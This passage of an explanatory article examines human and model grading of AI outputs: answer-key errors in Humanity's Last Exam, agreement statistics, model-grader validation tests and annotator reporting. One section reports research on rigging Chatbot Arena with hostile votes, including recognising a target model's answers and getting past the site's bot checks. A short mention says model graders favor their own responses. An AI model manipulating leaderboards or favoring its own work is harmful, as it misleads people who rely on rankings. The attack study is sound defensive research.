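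This is a fairer target, since nobody can agree closely with experts who disagree among themselves. But the target depends on which experts take part. One of the three had trained with another, and people who trained together may agree more than independent experts would.

### When non-experts are good enough

Crowdworkers agreed with professionals much more closely on English-to-German, ordering 42 of the 45 pairs the same way. These included 20 of the 21 pairs of machine systems, so a team that only wanted to rank the machines would have learned little more from professionals.

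*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared trained annotators with crowdworkers on political texts. The three researchers took one classification task from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts per task. They are PhD students trained in political science, but not specialists in all 14 subjects. They labeled the texts independently, as did 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models, all with the same written instructions.

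Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with the students substantially less often. The gap between the students and the crowdworkers may be due to training or attention. The students did not need specialist knowledge of each subject to label consistently.

Agreement may have been higher because the students had checked and revised the instructions themselves, so they knew them better than an outsider would. It may also have been higher because GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, had helped draft the instructions. The students could not look anything up, so the study provides little evidence about tasks that depend on outside knowledge.

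A rubric can supply some of that knowledge. If a pharmacist adds a list of acceptable drugs and doses to the warfarin rubric, a careful layperson can apply it to most answers. Experts may then be more useful writing the rubric than grading, although someone still has to judge answers that the list does not cover.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Putting expert knowledge into an answer key makes grading easy, but every mistake in the key then affects every model's score. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in 2025, has 2,500 public multiple-choice and short-answer questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, organized it. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that OpenAI's o3-mini compares each response with the key, under instructions not to solve the problem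 or argue for a different answer.

Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

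Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose questions in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second, organizers and reviewers approved the best questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require reviewers in either round to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. Many of these questions call for graduate-level expertise, so five minutes would often be too short for a full check.

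The model test made this worse because a question with a wrong key passes it easily, since a model that gives the right answer is marked as failing. Suppose the 70,000 attempts were all different questions, 5% of them (3,500) had wrong keys, and all of those passed. Wrong keys would then make up 3,500 / 13,000, or 27%, of the questions sent to reviewers. The 5% is only an assumption, but any test that keeps the questions models "fail" will tend to raise the share of questions with wrong keys.

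### Why the audits of the exam disagree

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human experts and its own AI tools to audit 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published evidence conflicted with the answers to 29% of them (±3.7 points), according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

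One question asked how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials, and concluded that an ampule should be used immediately. Another question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The keyed answer was oganesson, which is probably a solid and of which only five atoms have ever been made. A pharmacist could settle the first dispute by checking the standard, but the second depends partly on what counts as a gas and as terrestrial matter.

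The organizers ran their own checks and reported lower rates.

| Audit | Questions | What counts as a problem | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published evidence conflicts with the answer | 29% |
| Organizers, single-expert standard | A set in biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagrees | 25% |
| Organizers, several reviewers | The same set | Disagreement remains after further review | 18% |
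| Organizers, whole exam | Samples of 200 from all subjects | Auditors, authors and organizers agree there is an error | 15.4% |

FutureHouse's 29% is close to the organizers' 25%, even though they reviewed different sets of questions. Most of the drop from 25% to 18% comes from a stricter standard for rejecting a question. Of every 25 questions that one expert rejected, further review cleared about seven. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

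The organizers add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. That is a good reason not to call such an answer wrong, but it also means outsiders can't check it, even though the organizers describe the exam's answers as "easily verifiable".

The 15.4% figure comes from a different mix of subjects, since 41% of the exam is mathematics, and from a second audit, after the organizers had removed or revised the kinds of questions that caused trouble in the first. With a sample of 200, its margin of error is about 5 points. The auditors, students from leading US universities, solved the questions in full and discussed each apparent error with the organizers and the question's author. Authors can correct an auditor's misunderstanding, but they also have a stake in keeping their questions.

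Even if only 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, which is the lowest estimate, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%. A much higher score would suggest that the model had learned some of the wrong answers.

### What the corrections did to scores

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole public exam in *HLE-Verified*. Most of them work at Alibaba, which also develops language models. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then passed 668 questions unchanged. In a second stage, two outside teams proposed repairs, and in-house experts chose or combined them to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are marked as uncertain.

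The 668 questions that passed make up 27% of the exam, but the other 73% did not necessarily have wrong answers. Zhai and colleagues passed a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. They also revised faulty worked solutions, which do not affect scores, and labelled questions uncertain when they lacked the expertise to settle them.

Their results allow a rough estimate of the share of questions with faults that could affect scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation for the other six models gives 24% to 29%. Some of the changes only fixed notation, and the uncertain questions may contain more errors.

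| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections raised every model's overall score by 8 to 12 points but did not change the overall ranking. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first.

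The size of the gains may be misleading, because models helped with the corrections. Experts were more likely to recheck a key that strong models rejected, and they could see answers proposed by models while making repairs. Both would tend to move the key toward the models' answers. Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to experts, and there is no sign that they favored Alibaba's own model, which had the third-smallest gain of the seven. A stronger test would have new experts solve a random sample of the revised questions without seeing the models' answers or either key.

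### Why qualified experts disagree

Experts also disagree with each other when they grade. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether answers from five language models were correct. On average, they gave the same verdict 84.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.612.

Suppose an answer about warfarin recommends paracetamol for the father's knee but says nothing about dose. One pharmacist passes it on the criterion about a safer painkiller, and another fails it. There are three possible reasons:

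- **Error.** Regular use of paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect, and the first pharmacist may not know this.
- **Ambiguity.** Both know it, but the criterion does not say whether an answer has to mention dose.
- **Professional judgment.** Both know it and read the criterion the same way, but one thinks the warning is essential and the other thinks it would put patients off the safest option available.

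Disagreements that come from error, ambiguity and judgment call for different responses. Evidence can correct an error, as when an HLE reviewer produced a decades-old paper. Clearer wording can resolve an ambiguity. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified vague instructions, agreement rose among the human annotators and between them and the models. If two experts still disagree after seeing the same evidence and agreeing on the wording, they probably differ in judgment.

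Graders should record their verdicts before discussing them, because a junior doctor may defer to a senior one without being persuaded.

Disagreement can also vary with the quality being judged. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the same 60 emotional-support replies on three qualities. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low figure for Endorse, since the experts agreed well on the other two qualities. The figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Reporting only the average kappa of 0.63 would hide the low agreement on Endorse.

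Nakamura and colleagues found that people and models tended to disagree on the same texts, and they take this as a sign of ambiguity. Disagreement often does come from ambiguity, but it can also arise because a text is difficult to judge. For example, doctors may disagree about a subtle dosing error even though only one verdict is correct.

### When to take a majority vote

A majority vote works well when there is one correct verdict, each grader is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent. Suppose these conditions held for the German physicians, and that all were equally accurate. If each is right with probability p, two of them give the same verdict when both are right or both are wrong:

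agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.841, so p ≈ 0.913

The majority of three such physicians is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.979

Voting would cut the error rate from about 9% to 2%, but it would not remove errors that the physicians share. On a question where each physician has a 40% chance of being right, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer to 35%.

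A vote can also discard an important verdict. If two doctors pass an answer and a third notices that the dose is ten times too high, the team should check the dose instead of counting votes. In the German study, one more physician's rating settled 2,537 of 2,770 unresolved answers. That is useful for completing a dataset, but it does not show that the deciding verdicts were right.

When experts disagree because their professional judgments differ, the spread of their verdicts is part of the result. Suppose five doctors each judge 100 answers from each of two models. All five pass the same 60 of model A's answers and fail the other 40. Three of the five pass every answer from model B.

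| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score by majority vote | 60% | 100% |
| Average share of doctors who pass an answer | 60% | 60% |
| Answers on which the doctors disagree | 0 | 100 |

Model B gets a perfect score under majority vote, although two in five doctors would reject each of its answers. Averaging gives both models the same score, although no doctor accepts 40 of model A's answers. Readers therefore need the number of disputed answers as well as a score. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range of results that allows for ambiguous items, and using disagreement among language models to find those items with little effort.

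### Careless and hostile votes

All of this assumes that graders are trying to judge well, but on public leaderboards some may not be. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or a tie. The site turns the votes into a ranking without checking what the voters know.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much bad votes could change the ranking. They took 55,000 published votes on 64 models, treated the original ranking as correct, then replaced some of the votes and followed three models.

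When random votes replaced 10% of the votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and a third stayed at 21st. When the 10% were instead hostile votes cast to promote one of these three models, the promoted model rose by at least four places in each case.

Five places can be a small difference in score, because neighboring models in a long ranking can be almost tied, but the reported results give only places. The dataset is also small, with about 1,700 votes per model on average. Random votes favor no model, so their effect on the order should shrink as votes accumulate. Chatbot Arena had collected about two million by October 2024. Hostile votes all shift the ranking in the same direction, so a larger total does not reduce their effect if their share stays the same.

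The site hides the models' names, so an attacker has to recognize the target model's answers to cast hostile votes. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that recognized 91% to 100% of the target's answers and wrongly flagged 10% to 13% of other models' answers. It needs the probabilities the target assigns to each word, which the model's developer would have. They also used a program to get past the live site's bot checks and submit 100 votes, all ties to avoid distorting the ranking. This shows that an attack was possible in 2024, but not that anyone carried one out. It is also unknown what share of real votes are careless.

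Removing voters who disagree with the majority would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, but they agreed little on qualities such as reasoning and organization, with kappa between −0.12 and 0.27. A filter based on agreement would remove careful voters along with careless ones, and a hostile voter could avoid it by choosing prompts on which honest people disagree.

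Comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's may work better, because people who disagree about single answers often agree about which models are better. But this requires many votes from each person, and an attacker who keeps changing IP addresses can look like many people who each voted only a few times.

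## How errors by human graders carry over to model graders

Few teams can afford to have experts grade every answer. For the main results of GDPval, the benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons for each model on each of 220 tasks. Those 1,980 comparisons per model took over an hour each on average. Most rubric benchmarks use model graders instead, as *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* notes.

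A team usually justifies its model grader by having people grade a small sample and reporting how often the model gives the same verdicts. This check treats every human verdict as correct, even the wrong ones. If the pharmacists who graded the sample all believe that naproxen is safe with warfarin, a model grader that rejects answers saying so will score lower than one that accepts them. The team may then pick the worse grader and use it on thousands of answers that no pharmacist reads.

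### Agreement with experts and between experts

Patwardhan and colleagues built an experimental grader from GPT-5 that compares a model's work with a professional's and picks a winner or declares a tie. Two graders agree fully if they choose the same result, and count as half agreeing if one declares a tie and the other picks a winner. On this measure, the model grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71%. Two graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time.

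A gap of five points sounds small, but disagreement among the experts makes the model grader look closer to them than it may be. As with the German physicians, agreement gives an estimate of accuracy if every comparison has one right answer and graders make their mistakes independently. Leaving ties aside, the experts' agreement of 70.8% implies that each is right with probability p ≈ 0.82. If the model is right with probability q, then:

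agreement between model and expert = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.657, so q ≈ 0.74

Under these assumptions, the model grader is wrong on 26% of comparisons and an expert on 18%. Even a perfect grader would agree with an expert only 82% of the time. The model's true accuracy could be lower than 74%, because any mistakes it shares with the experts, such as preferring a polished layout to a correct calculation, would raise its agreement with them.

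The model grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favor their own responses. Experts also agreed less with each other about the more capable models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's, so their grades are a weaker check on the model grader for those models. The team still recommends expert comparison.

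Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, went further and removed people from the grading altogether. Their benchmark scores financial research reports that ten commercial systems wrote in answer to 104 real user queries. Language models generated 14,450 yes-or-no criteria from the reports. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three language models then judged the same sample of 4,052 pairs of a criterion and a report.

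| | Raw agreement | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Between a model and an analyst | 84.8% | 0.694 |
| Between two analysts | 81.1% | 0.622 |

Models agree with analysts more often than analysts agree with each other. This would happen if the models made fewer random mistakes than the analysts. The calculation used for GDPval would then put each analyst's accuracy at about 89% and each model's at about 94%. Agreement rates alone cannot show whether this is the explanation or whether the models are no more accurate than the analysts but tend to make the same mistakes.

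After this check, Luan and colleagues used the three models to choose the final criteria, keeping a criterion only if all three models agreed on all ten reports for its query and it separated at least one report from the others. This left 2,600 of the 14,450 criteria.

When the models and the analysts were each unanimous, they gave the same verdict on 98.7% of items, which is good evidence that unanimous models are usually right by the analysts' standard. But the analysts were split on 569 of the 3,436 items on which the models were unanimous, or about one in six, so three models can agree on a criterion that divides people who know the subject. The filter may also favor shallow criteria, because when one model repeated its grading, its verdicts changed most often on criteria about insight and least often on criteria about following instructions. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria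 "gold", but they explain that the word means the criteria are reproducible and informative, not that each item is proven correct.

### Checking verdicts on single criteria

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* presents RuVerBench, which tests model graders on one criterion at a time. It has 2,458 human-labeled verdicts, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on records of AI agents doing coding work. It scores graders by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on criteria that were met and their accuracy on criteria that were not, so a grader that passes everything would score 50%.

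| | Research reports | Coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models are about as accurate as the human graders, but their remaining errors can still change a benchmark's results. Suppose a grader judges 89.4% of criteria correctly, with the same accuracy on criteria the answer met and those it didn't. A model that meets 80% of the criteria would then score 74%, and one that meets 20% would score 26%, so the gap between them would shrink from 60 points to 47. Graders would probably make more errors on messier rubrics, because the researchers measured accuracy after removing criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or lacked the evidence needed for a verdict.

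Each professional team the researchers chose had been more than 90% accurate in the pilot round. The main text does not give the annotators' degrees or fields. Pilot accuracy may be enough for checking whether a report follows a citation format, but judging a criterion about a scientific fact could require more knowledge.

A hired team and an internal group labeled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then rechecked the rest. This can correct a mistake made by only one group, but when both groups make the same mistake, the wrong label stays in the answer key and a model that gives the right verdict loses a point.

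The human average is a poor measure of such mistakes. The two groups disagree on 9.6% of items, and on each of these one group matches the final label and the other does not. When they agree, both match it automatically. Their average raw accuracy must therefore be 100% − 9.6% / 2 = 95.2%, however many of the shared labels are wrong.

Both groups of annotators could plausibly have made the same mistakes because the work was difficult. The coding records average 49,400 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word), about the length of a short book. Annotation took about 500 person-hours in total, or 12 minutes per item for both groups combined. Annotators could apply what they learned about a record to several criteria, but both groups could still miss the same line.

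### Experts and non-experts as the standard

A model grader can look better or worse depending on who supplies the human verdicts. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi et al., 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 existing datasets with human judgments, and tested 11 language models on it. On tasks with graded scores, such as rating a summary from 1 to 5, every model's scores correlated more strongly with non-experts' scores than with experts' scores.

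One possible reason that models agree more with non-experts is that both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter standards from their field. Bavaresco and colleagues call this speculative. Experts and non-experts also mostly rated different datasets, so the experts may have had harder tasks. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores varied greatly by dataset, from 0.17 on one set of translations to 0.82 on a set of solutions to math problems. On DICES-350, a set of safety judgments with separate expert and crowdworker labels, GPT-4o's kappa was about the same with both, at −0.20 and −0.22.

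The models are from 2024, so these figures do not show how well current models grade. But a benchmark team that checks its model grader against crowdworkers because they are cheaper may still get a higher agreement figure than it would with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues also warn that people and models may appear to agree because similar biases affect both, and that some tasks may require validating the human annotators too.

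### High agreement from failing almost everything

Raw agreement can be high even when a grader is useless, if one verdict is much more common than the other. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns records of AI agents' mistakes into benchmarks. A model under test receives the record up to just before the mistake and has to take the next step. Three model graders score the step from 0 to 5, and it passes if their average is at least 4.

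To check the model graders, pairs of human annotators independently scored a sample of 84 responses. Each human verdict was compared with the panel of model graders, for a total of 168 comparisons. The counts below were calculated from the percentages that Min and colleagues report.

| | Annotator passes | Annotator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel passes | 17 | 21 | 38 |
| Panel fails | 11 | 119 | 130 |
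| Total | 28 | 140 | 168 |

The panel agreed with the annotators in 136 of 168 comparisons (81.0%). But the annotators passed only 28 of the 168 (16.7%), so a program that failed every response would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time.

Kappa would be 0 for that program and is 0.40 for the panel, so the panel detects some of what the annotators see. The panel also passes more responses than the annotators do (22.6% against 16.7%), and the annotators failed more than half of the responses that the panel passes.

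Min and colleagues take the panel's kappa, which is higher than the 0.31 between the two annotators, as support for the automated grading. This support is weak because the human grades used as the standard are so unreliable. The reported figures imply that the annotators disagreed on 16 of the 84 responses and both passed only 6. Six is too few to show whether the panel can identify a good response.

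### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding when a model can replace people, which agreement figures alone do not provide. The rule tests whether the model matches a group of people about as well as one of the group's own members does.

1. At least three people and the model grade the same answers, usually 50 to 100 of them.
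2. The researcher sets one person aside, say pharmacist A. For each answer, the researcher calculates the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict as A, and the share who gave the same verdict as the model.
3. The model gets a point for the answer if its share is at least as high as A's, and A gets a point if A's share is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
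4. The researcher divides each total by the number of answers and tests whether A's lead over the model is significantly smaller than a chosen margin. The margin allows for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and adjusts the results for having run several tests.
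6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The margin can make a large difference. Suppose that, on 100 answers, the model matches the other two pharmacists better than A does on 5, A matches them better on 15, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model gets 85 points and A gets 95, a lead of 0.10 for A. The standard error of that lead is about 0.044, so the lead is 2.3 standard errors below the expert margin of 0.20 (p ≈ 0.01). The model therefore counts as beating A, even though A was the closer match three times as often. If the results for B and C are the same, the model passes.

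Disagreement among the human graders can also help the model. With three people and yes-or-no verdicts, the model can lose to a person only on an answer where all three people agree. If A and B pass an answer and C fails it, setting A aside leaves B and C, who disagree, so any verdict matches exactly one of them and the model ties with A. The same is true for B. Setting C aside leaves A and B, and C matches neither of them, so the model can only tie or win.

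This can let even a useless grader pass. The table shows the expected results for a grader that decides every verdict by coin toss, assuming that the three human graders are equally reliable and pass half of the answers.

| Kappa between people | Answers on which all three agree | Person is closer, per 100 answers | Coin is closer, per 100 answers | Person's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 85% | 42.5 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
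| 0.40 | 55% | 27.5 | 7.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 20 | 10 | 0.10 |

With a margin of 0.2, the coin clearly fails against human graders whose kappa is 0.80, but it usually passes against graders whose kappa is 0.20 if there are a few hundred answers.

Calderon and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which a model is less likely to pass when people disagree a lot, because inconsistent verdicts make it hard to establish statistically whether the model or a person is the better match. Both effects are real, and the margin and the number of answers determine which is stronger. A small margin leaves little room for noise, while a large one can exceed a person's entire advantage over a coin flip. Calderon and colleagues advise using a smaller margin when agreement between people is low.

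### A pass against a panel that disagrees

An evaluation of Redpine Science, a search service for scientific papers, shows that a pass can mean little. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026), written by employees of the company that sells the service, compared an AI agent's answers to 179 biomedical questions with and without access to it. A model grader, Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether each answer stated, contradicted or did not address the claims that a good answer needed. A second model, Jev, graded the same answers.

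Three biomedical experts with PhD-level training then labeled a sample. Before the labeling began, Dorm and Vesterbacka decided to call a model grader adequate only if the experts' alpha, a measure of their agreement, reached 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 on the three-way verdict.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Experts beaten in the alternative annotator test, with a margin of 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
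| Agreement with the majority of experts | 90% | 85% |
| Mean kappa with each expert (0.48 between experts) | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Both graders got the best possible result on the test, but the experts' alpha was only 0.53 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.49 on the three-way verdict. Dorm and Vesterbacka therefore did not call either grader adequate, explaining that the test "gets easier the more a panel disagrees among itself". They had set the minimum levels in advance, so they could not lower them after seeing the results, although the company had an interest in a favorable outcome.

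The graders' kappa values show that they did much better than chance, but the low alpha means the experts' verdicts are too inconsistent to establish how good the graders are. Alpha varied by subject, from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, although the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the alternative annotator test that does not need the same people to grade every item. The new test repeatedly draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how far alpha falls. By default, the model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) grows by significantly less than 10%.

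This test also becomes too easy to pass when people barely agree. Replacing one of three people's verdicts with random ones leaves only one of the three pairs agreeing more than chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. If alpha starts at 0.20, it drops by about 0.13, which is more than the permitted 0.08. If it starts at 0.05, it drops by only about 0.03, which is well within the permitted 0.095. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that a random grader never passed when human alpha was above 0.1 but started to pass below that. They recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

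There is some evidence that the newer test works well when the human verdicts are good. Omar and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10H, a dataset of simple pictures with known labels, where people identified the pictures correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. But naming the object in a picture is much easier than judging medical advice, and few free-form tasks have known labels that could confirm the result. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models limits every test based on human annotations.

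### Correcting the model grader's score

A team can also keep an imperfect model grader and correct its average score, using a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the model grader passes 70% of 1,000 outputs. Experts grade a random 100 of them and pass 60, while the model grader passes 72 of the same 100. The model grader is 12 points more generous than the experts on this sample, so the team subtracts 12 points from its overall pass rate:

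corrected pass rate = 70% − (72% − 60%) = 58%

The experts' 60% comes from only 100 outputs. The corrected figure also uses the other 900, of which the model grader passed a slightly smaller share. How much this reduces the margin of error depends on how often the model grader and the experts disagree. If the model passed 14 outputs that the experts failed and failed 2 that they passed, the corrected figure has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, compared with almost 10 for the experts' verdicts alone. The uncorrected 70% has a margin of only 3 points, but it is too high by the experts' standard.

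The correction assumes that the 100 outputs are a random sample. If the experts graded only short answers and the model grader inflates the scores of long ones more, the team will subtract too little. If the team samples some kinds of output more heavily, it needs to weight the results to compensate.

Dorm and Vesterbacka used this method to estimate how much access to Redpine Science improved the agent's answers. By the model grader's scores, access increased the share of required claims stated in the answers by 10.0 percentage points. The corrected estimate was 15.5 points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.9 to 33.0, which includes zero. The model grader gave equal scores to the answers with and without access on 88 of the 179 questions, and the experts had labeled only two of those 88.

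With so few labels, the estimate depends heavily on which questions are sampled. On a random core of 22 questions, the gain was 29.9 points when graded by the model and 24.9 when graded by experts. Applying the simple formula to that core alone gives 10.0 − (29.9 − 24.9), or 5.0 points. The published estimate also uses 18 more questions, with weights that account for how likely each was to be sampled.

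The correction does not remove mistakes that the experts share. In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose that 10 of the 60 outputs the experts passed recommend naproxen to someone taking warfarin, and that all the experts wrongly believe this is safe. A correct expert would have passed only 50, and the corrected pass rate would have been:

70% − (72% − 50%) = 48%

The published 58% is therefore 10 points higher than the correct figure of 48%. Having the same experts grade more outputs would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 10 points too high even if they graded all 1,000.

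The error can also distort a comparison between two models. If only one of them recommends naproxen, that model gains 10 points for giving dangerous advice. The difference between their scores is still correct if both recommend it equally often, because both scores are then too high by the same amount.

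## What papers disclose about their annotators

If a paper describes its benchmark's experts, a reader may suspect a mistake that all of them share, for example if dermatologists graded answers about drug interactions. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often papers describe their annotators. It audited 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025, all about natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, and all from venues linked to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

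### How the audit worked

An annotation task here means one set of instructions applied to one set of data. A paper in which pharmacists write reference answers and students grade a model's answers has two tasks, and it may describe one much better than the other.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation" and "crowdsourcing". They then recorded 26 categories of information about each task.

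| Group | Categories | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| General description | 5 | Topic, type of task, name of task, intended use, whether the guidelines are available |
| Agreement | 2 | The agreement statistic and its value |
| Workload | 4 | Number of annotators, number of items, annotators per item, items per annotator |
| Recruitment and qualifications | 5 | Source of annotators, screening of crowdworkers, training, language proficiency, expertise |
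| Compensation | 2 | Whether annotators were paid, and how much |
| Socio-demographics | 6 | Age, gender, country of origin, country of residence, education, political orientation |
| Quality control | 2 | Removal of bad annotations, method of settling disagreements |

Twelve people, from master's students to professors, first coded 41 papers by hand. At least two of them read each paper independently, then they settled their disagreements to produce an answer key for 72 tasks. Of six language models tested on the same job, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, matching the key on 79.9% of entries (average alpha 0.606). Two people working independently matched each other on 79.2% (alpha 0.585). Gemini then coded the 1,603 papers in the main audit, none of which were in the answer key.

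### A score for disclosure

To compare tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculate what they call a Reportage Score:

score = (applicable attributes that the paper reports) / (all applicable attributes)

Ten attributes apply to every task, while others apply only to some. For example, agreement applies only when each item has at least two annotators, and age, gender and political orientation apply only when the topic is subjective or social, such as hate speech.

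Suppose a paper's whole description of its grading is "A pharmacist graded all 200 answers." Only the ten universal attributes apply, because there is one grader and there are no crowdworkers.

| Attribute | Reported? |
|---|---|
| Source of annotators | Yes |
| Expertise | Yes |
| Education | Yes |
| Number of annotators | Yes |
| Number of items | Yes |
| Guidelines | No |
| Training | No |
| Language proficiency | No |
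| Compensation | No |
| Removal of bad annotations | No |

The score is 5/10, or 0.50. Three of the five points come from the word "pharmacist", because Gemini was instructed to count education as reported whenever a paper presented its annotators as experts. The score measures only how much a paper reports, so it would fall to 5/11, or 0.45, if a second pharmacist graded the same answers and the paper gave no agreement statistic, even though two graders are better than one.

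### What papers report and leave out

The table gives the share of tasks for which papers reported each attribute. The figures for the number of annotators, payment, agreement and disagreements are calculated from the audit's counts.

| Attribute | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Source of annotators | 90.4% |
| Expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Number of annotators | 63.0% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 55.9% |
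| Agreement statistic | 39.8% |
| Guidelines | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Method of settling disagreements | 23.9% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Papers usually report roughly where the annotators came from and how many items they covered, but rarely how they prepared or what happened when two of them disagreed. Two in three tasks lack guidelines that another team could use to repeat the work.

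The highest and lowest figures need careful reading. A paper counts as reporting the source of its annotators even if it gives only a single word, such as "students". At the low end, a paper that states that its annotators had no training counts the same as one that never mentions training, and some tasks had only one annotator, so no agreement statistic was possible. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also stress that a team may have trained its annotators without reporting it.

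Papers on subjective and social topics, where annotators' backgrounds can directly affect their judgments, did not systematically report more about their annotators than other papers did. They were somewhat more likely to report whether annotators were native speakers, but fewer than 35% did so.

### Stated expertise

The 86.5% for expertise includes 1,061 tasks that Gemini coded as needing no special knowledge, such as judging whether a headline is attractive. These count as reported even though there was no expertise to report, so the figure overstates how often papers describe their annotators' qualifications. Papers described the annotators' expertise for 1,245 of the other 1,606 tasks, or 77.5%.

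Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the overall rate barely changed, from 85.9% to 86.7%, but the rate among tasks that could need expertise improved from 66.0% to 80.4%. The overall rate stayed flat because the share of tasks that needed no expertise fell from 58.5% to 32.2%.

Even the 77.5% covers only what papers state, so the audit cannot show how often researchers verified the expertise they reported. A paper that calls its annotators "medical experts" counts as reporting expertise, whether or not anyone checked their licences. The audit records screening only for crowdworkers, and a minimum acceptance rate on earlier jobs is enough to count. For pharmacists hired directly, a paper that describes a licence check and a supervised test is counted the same as one that just says "pharmacists".

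### Graders get less description than dataset builders

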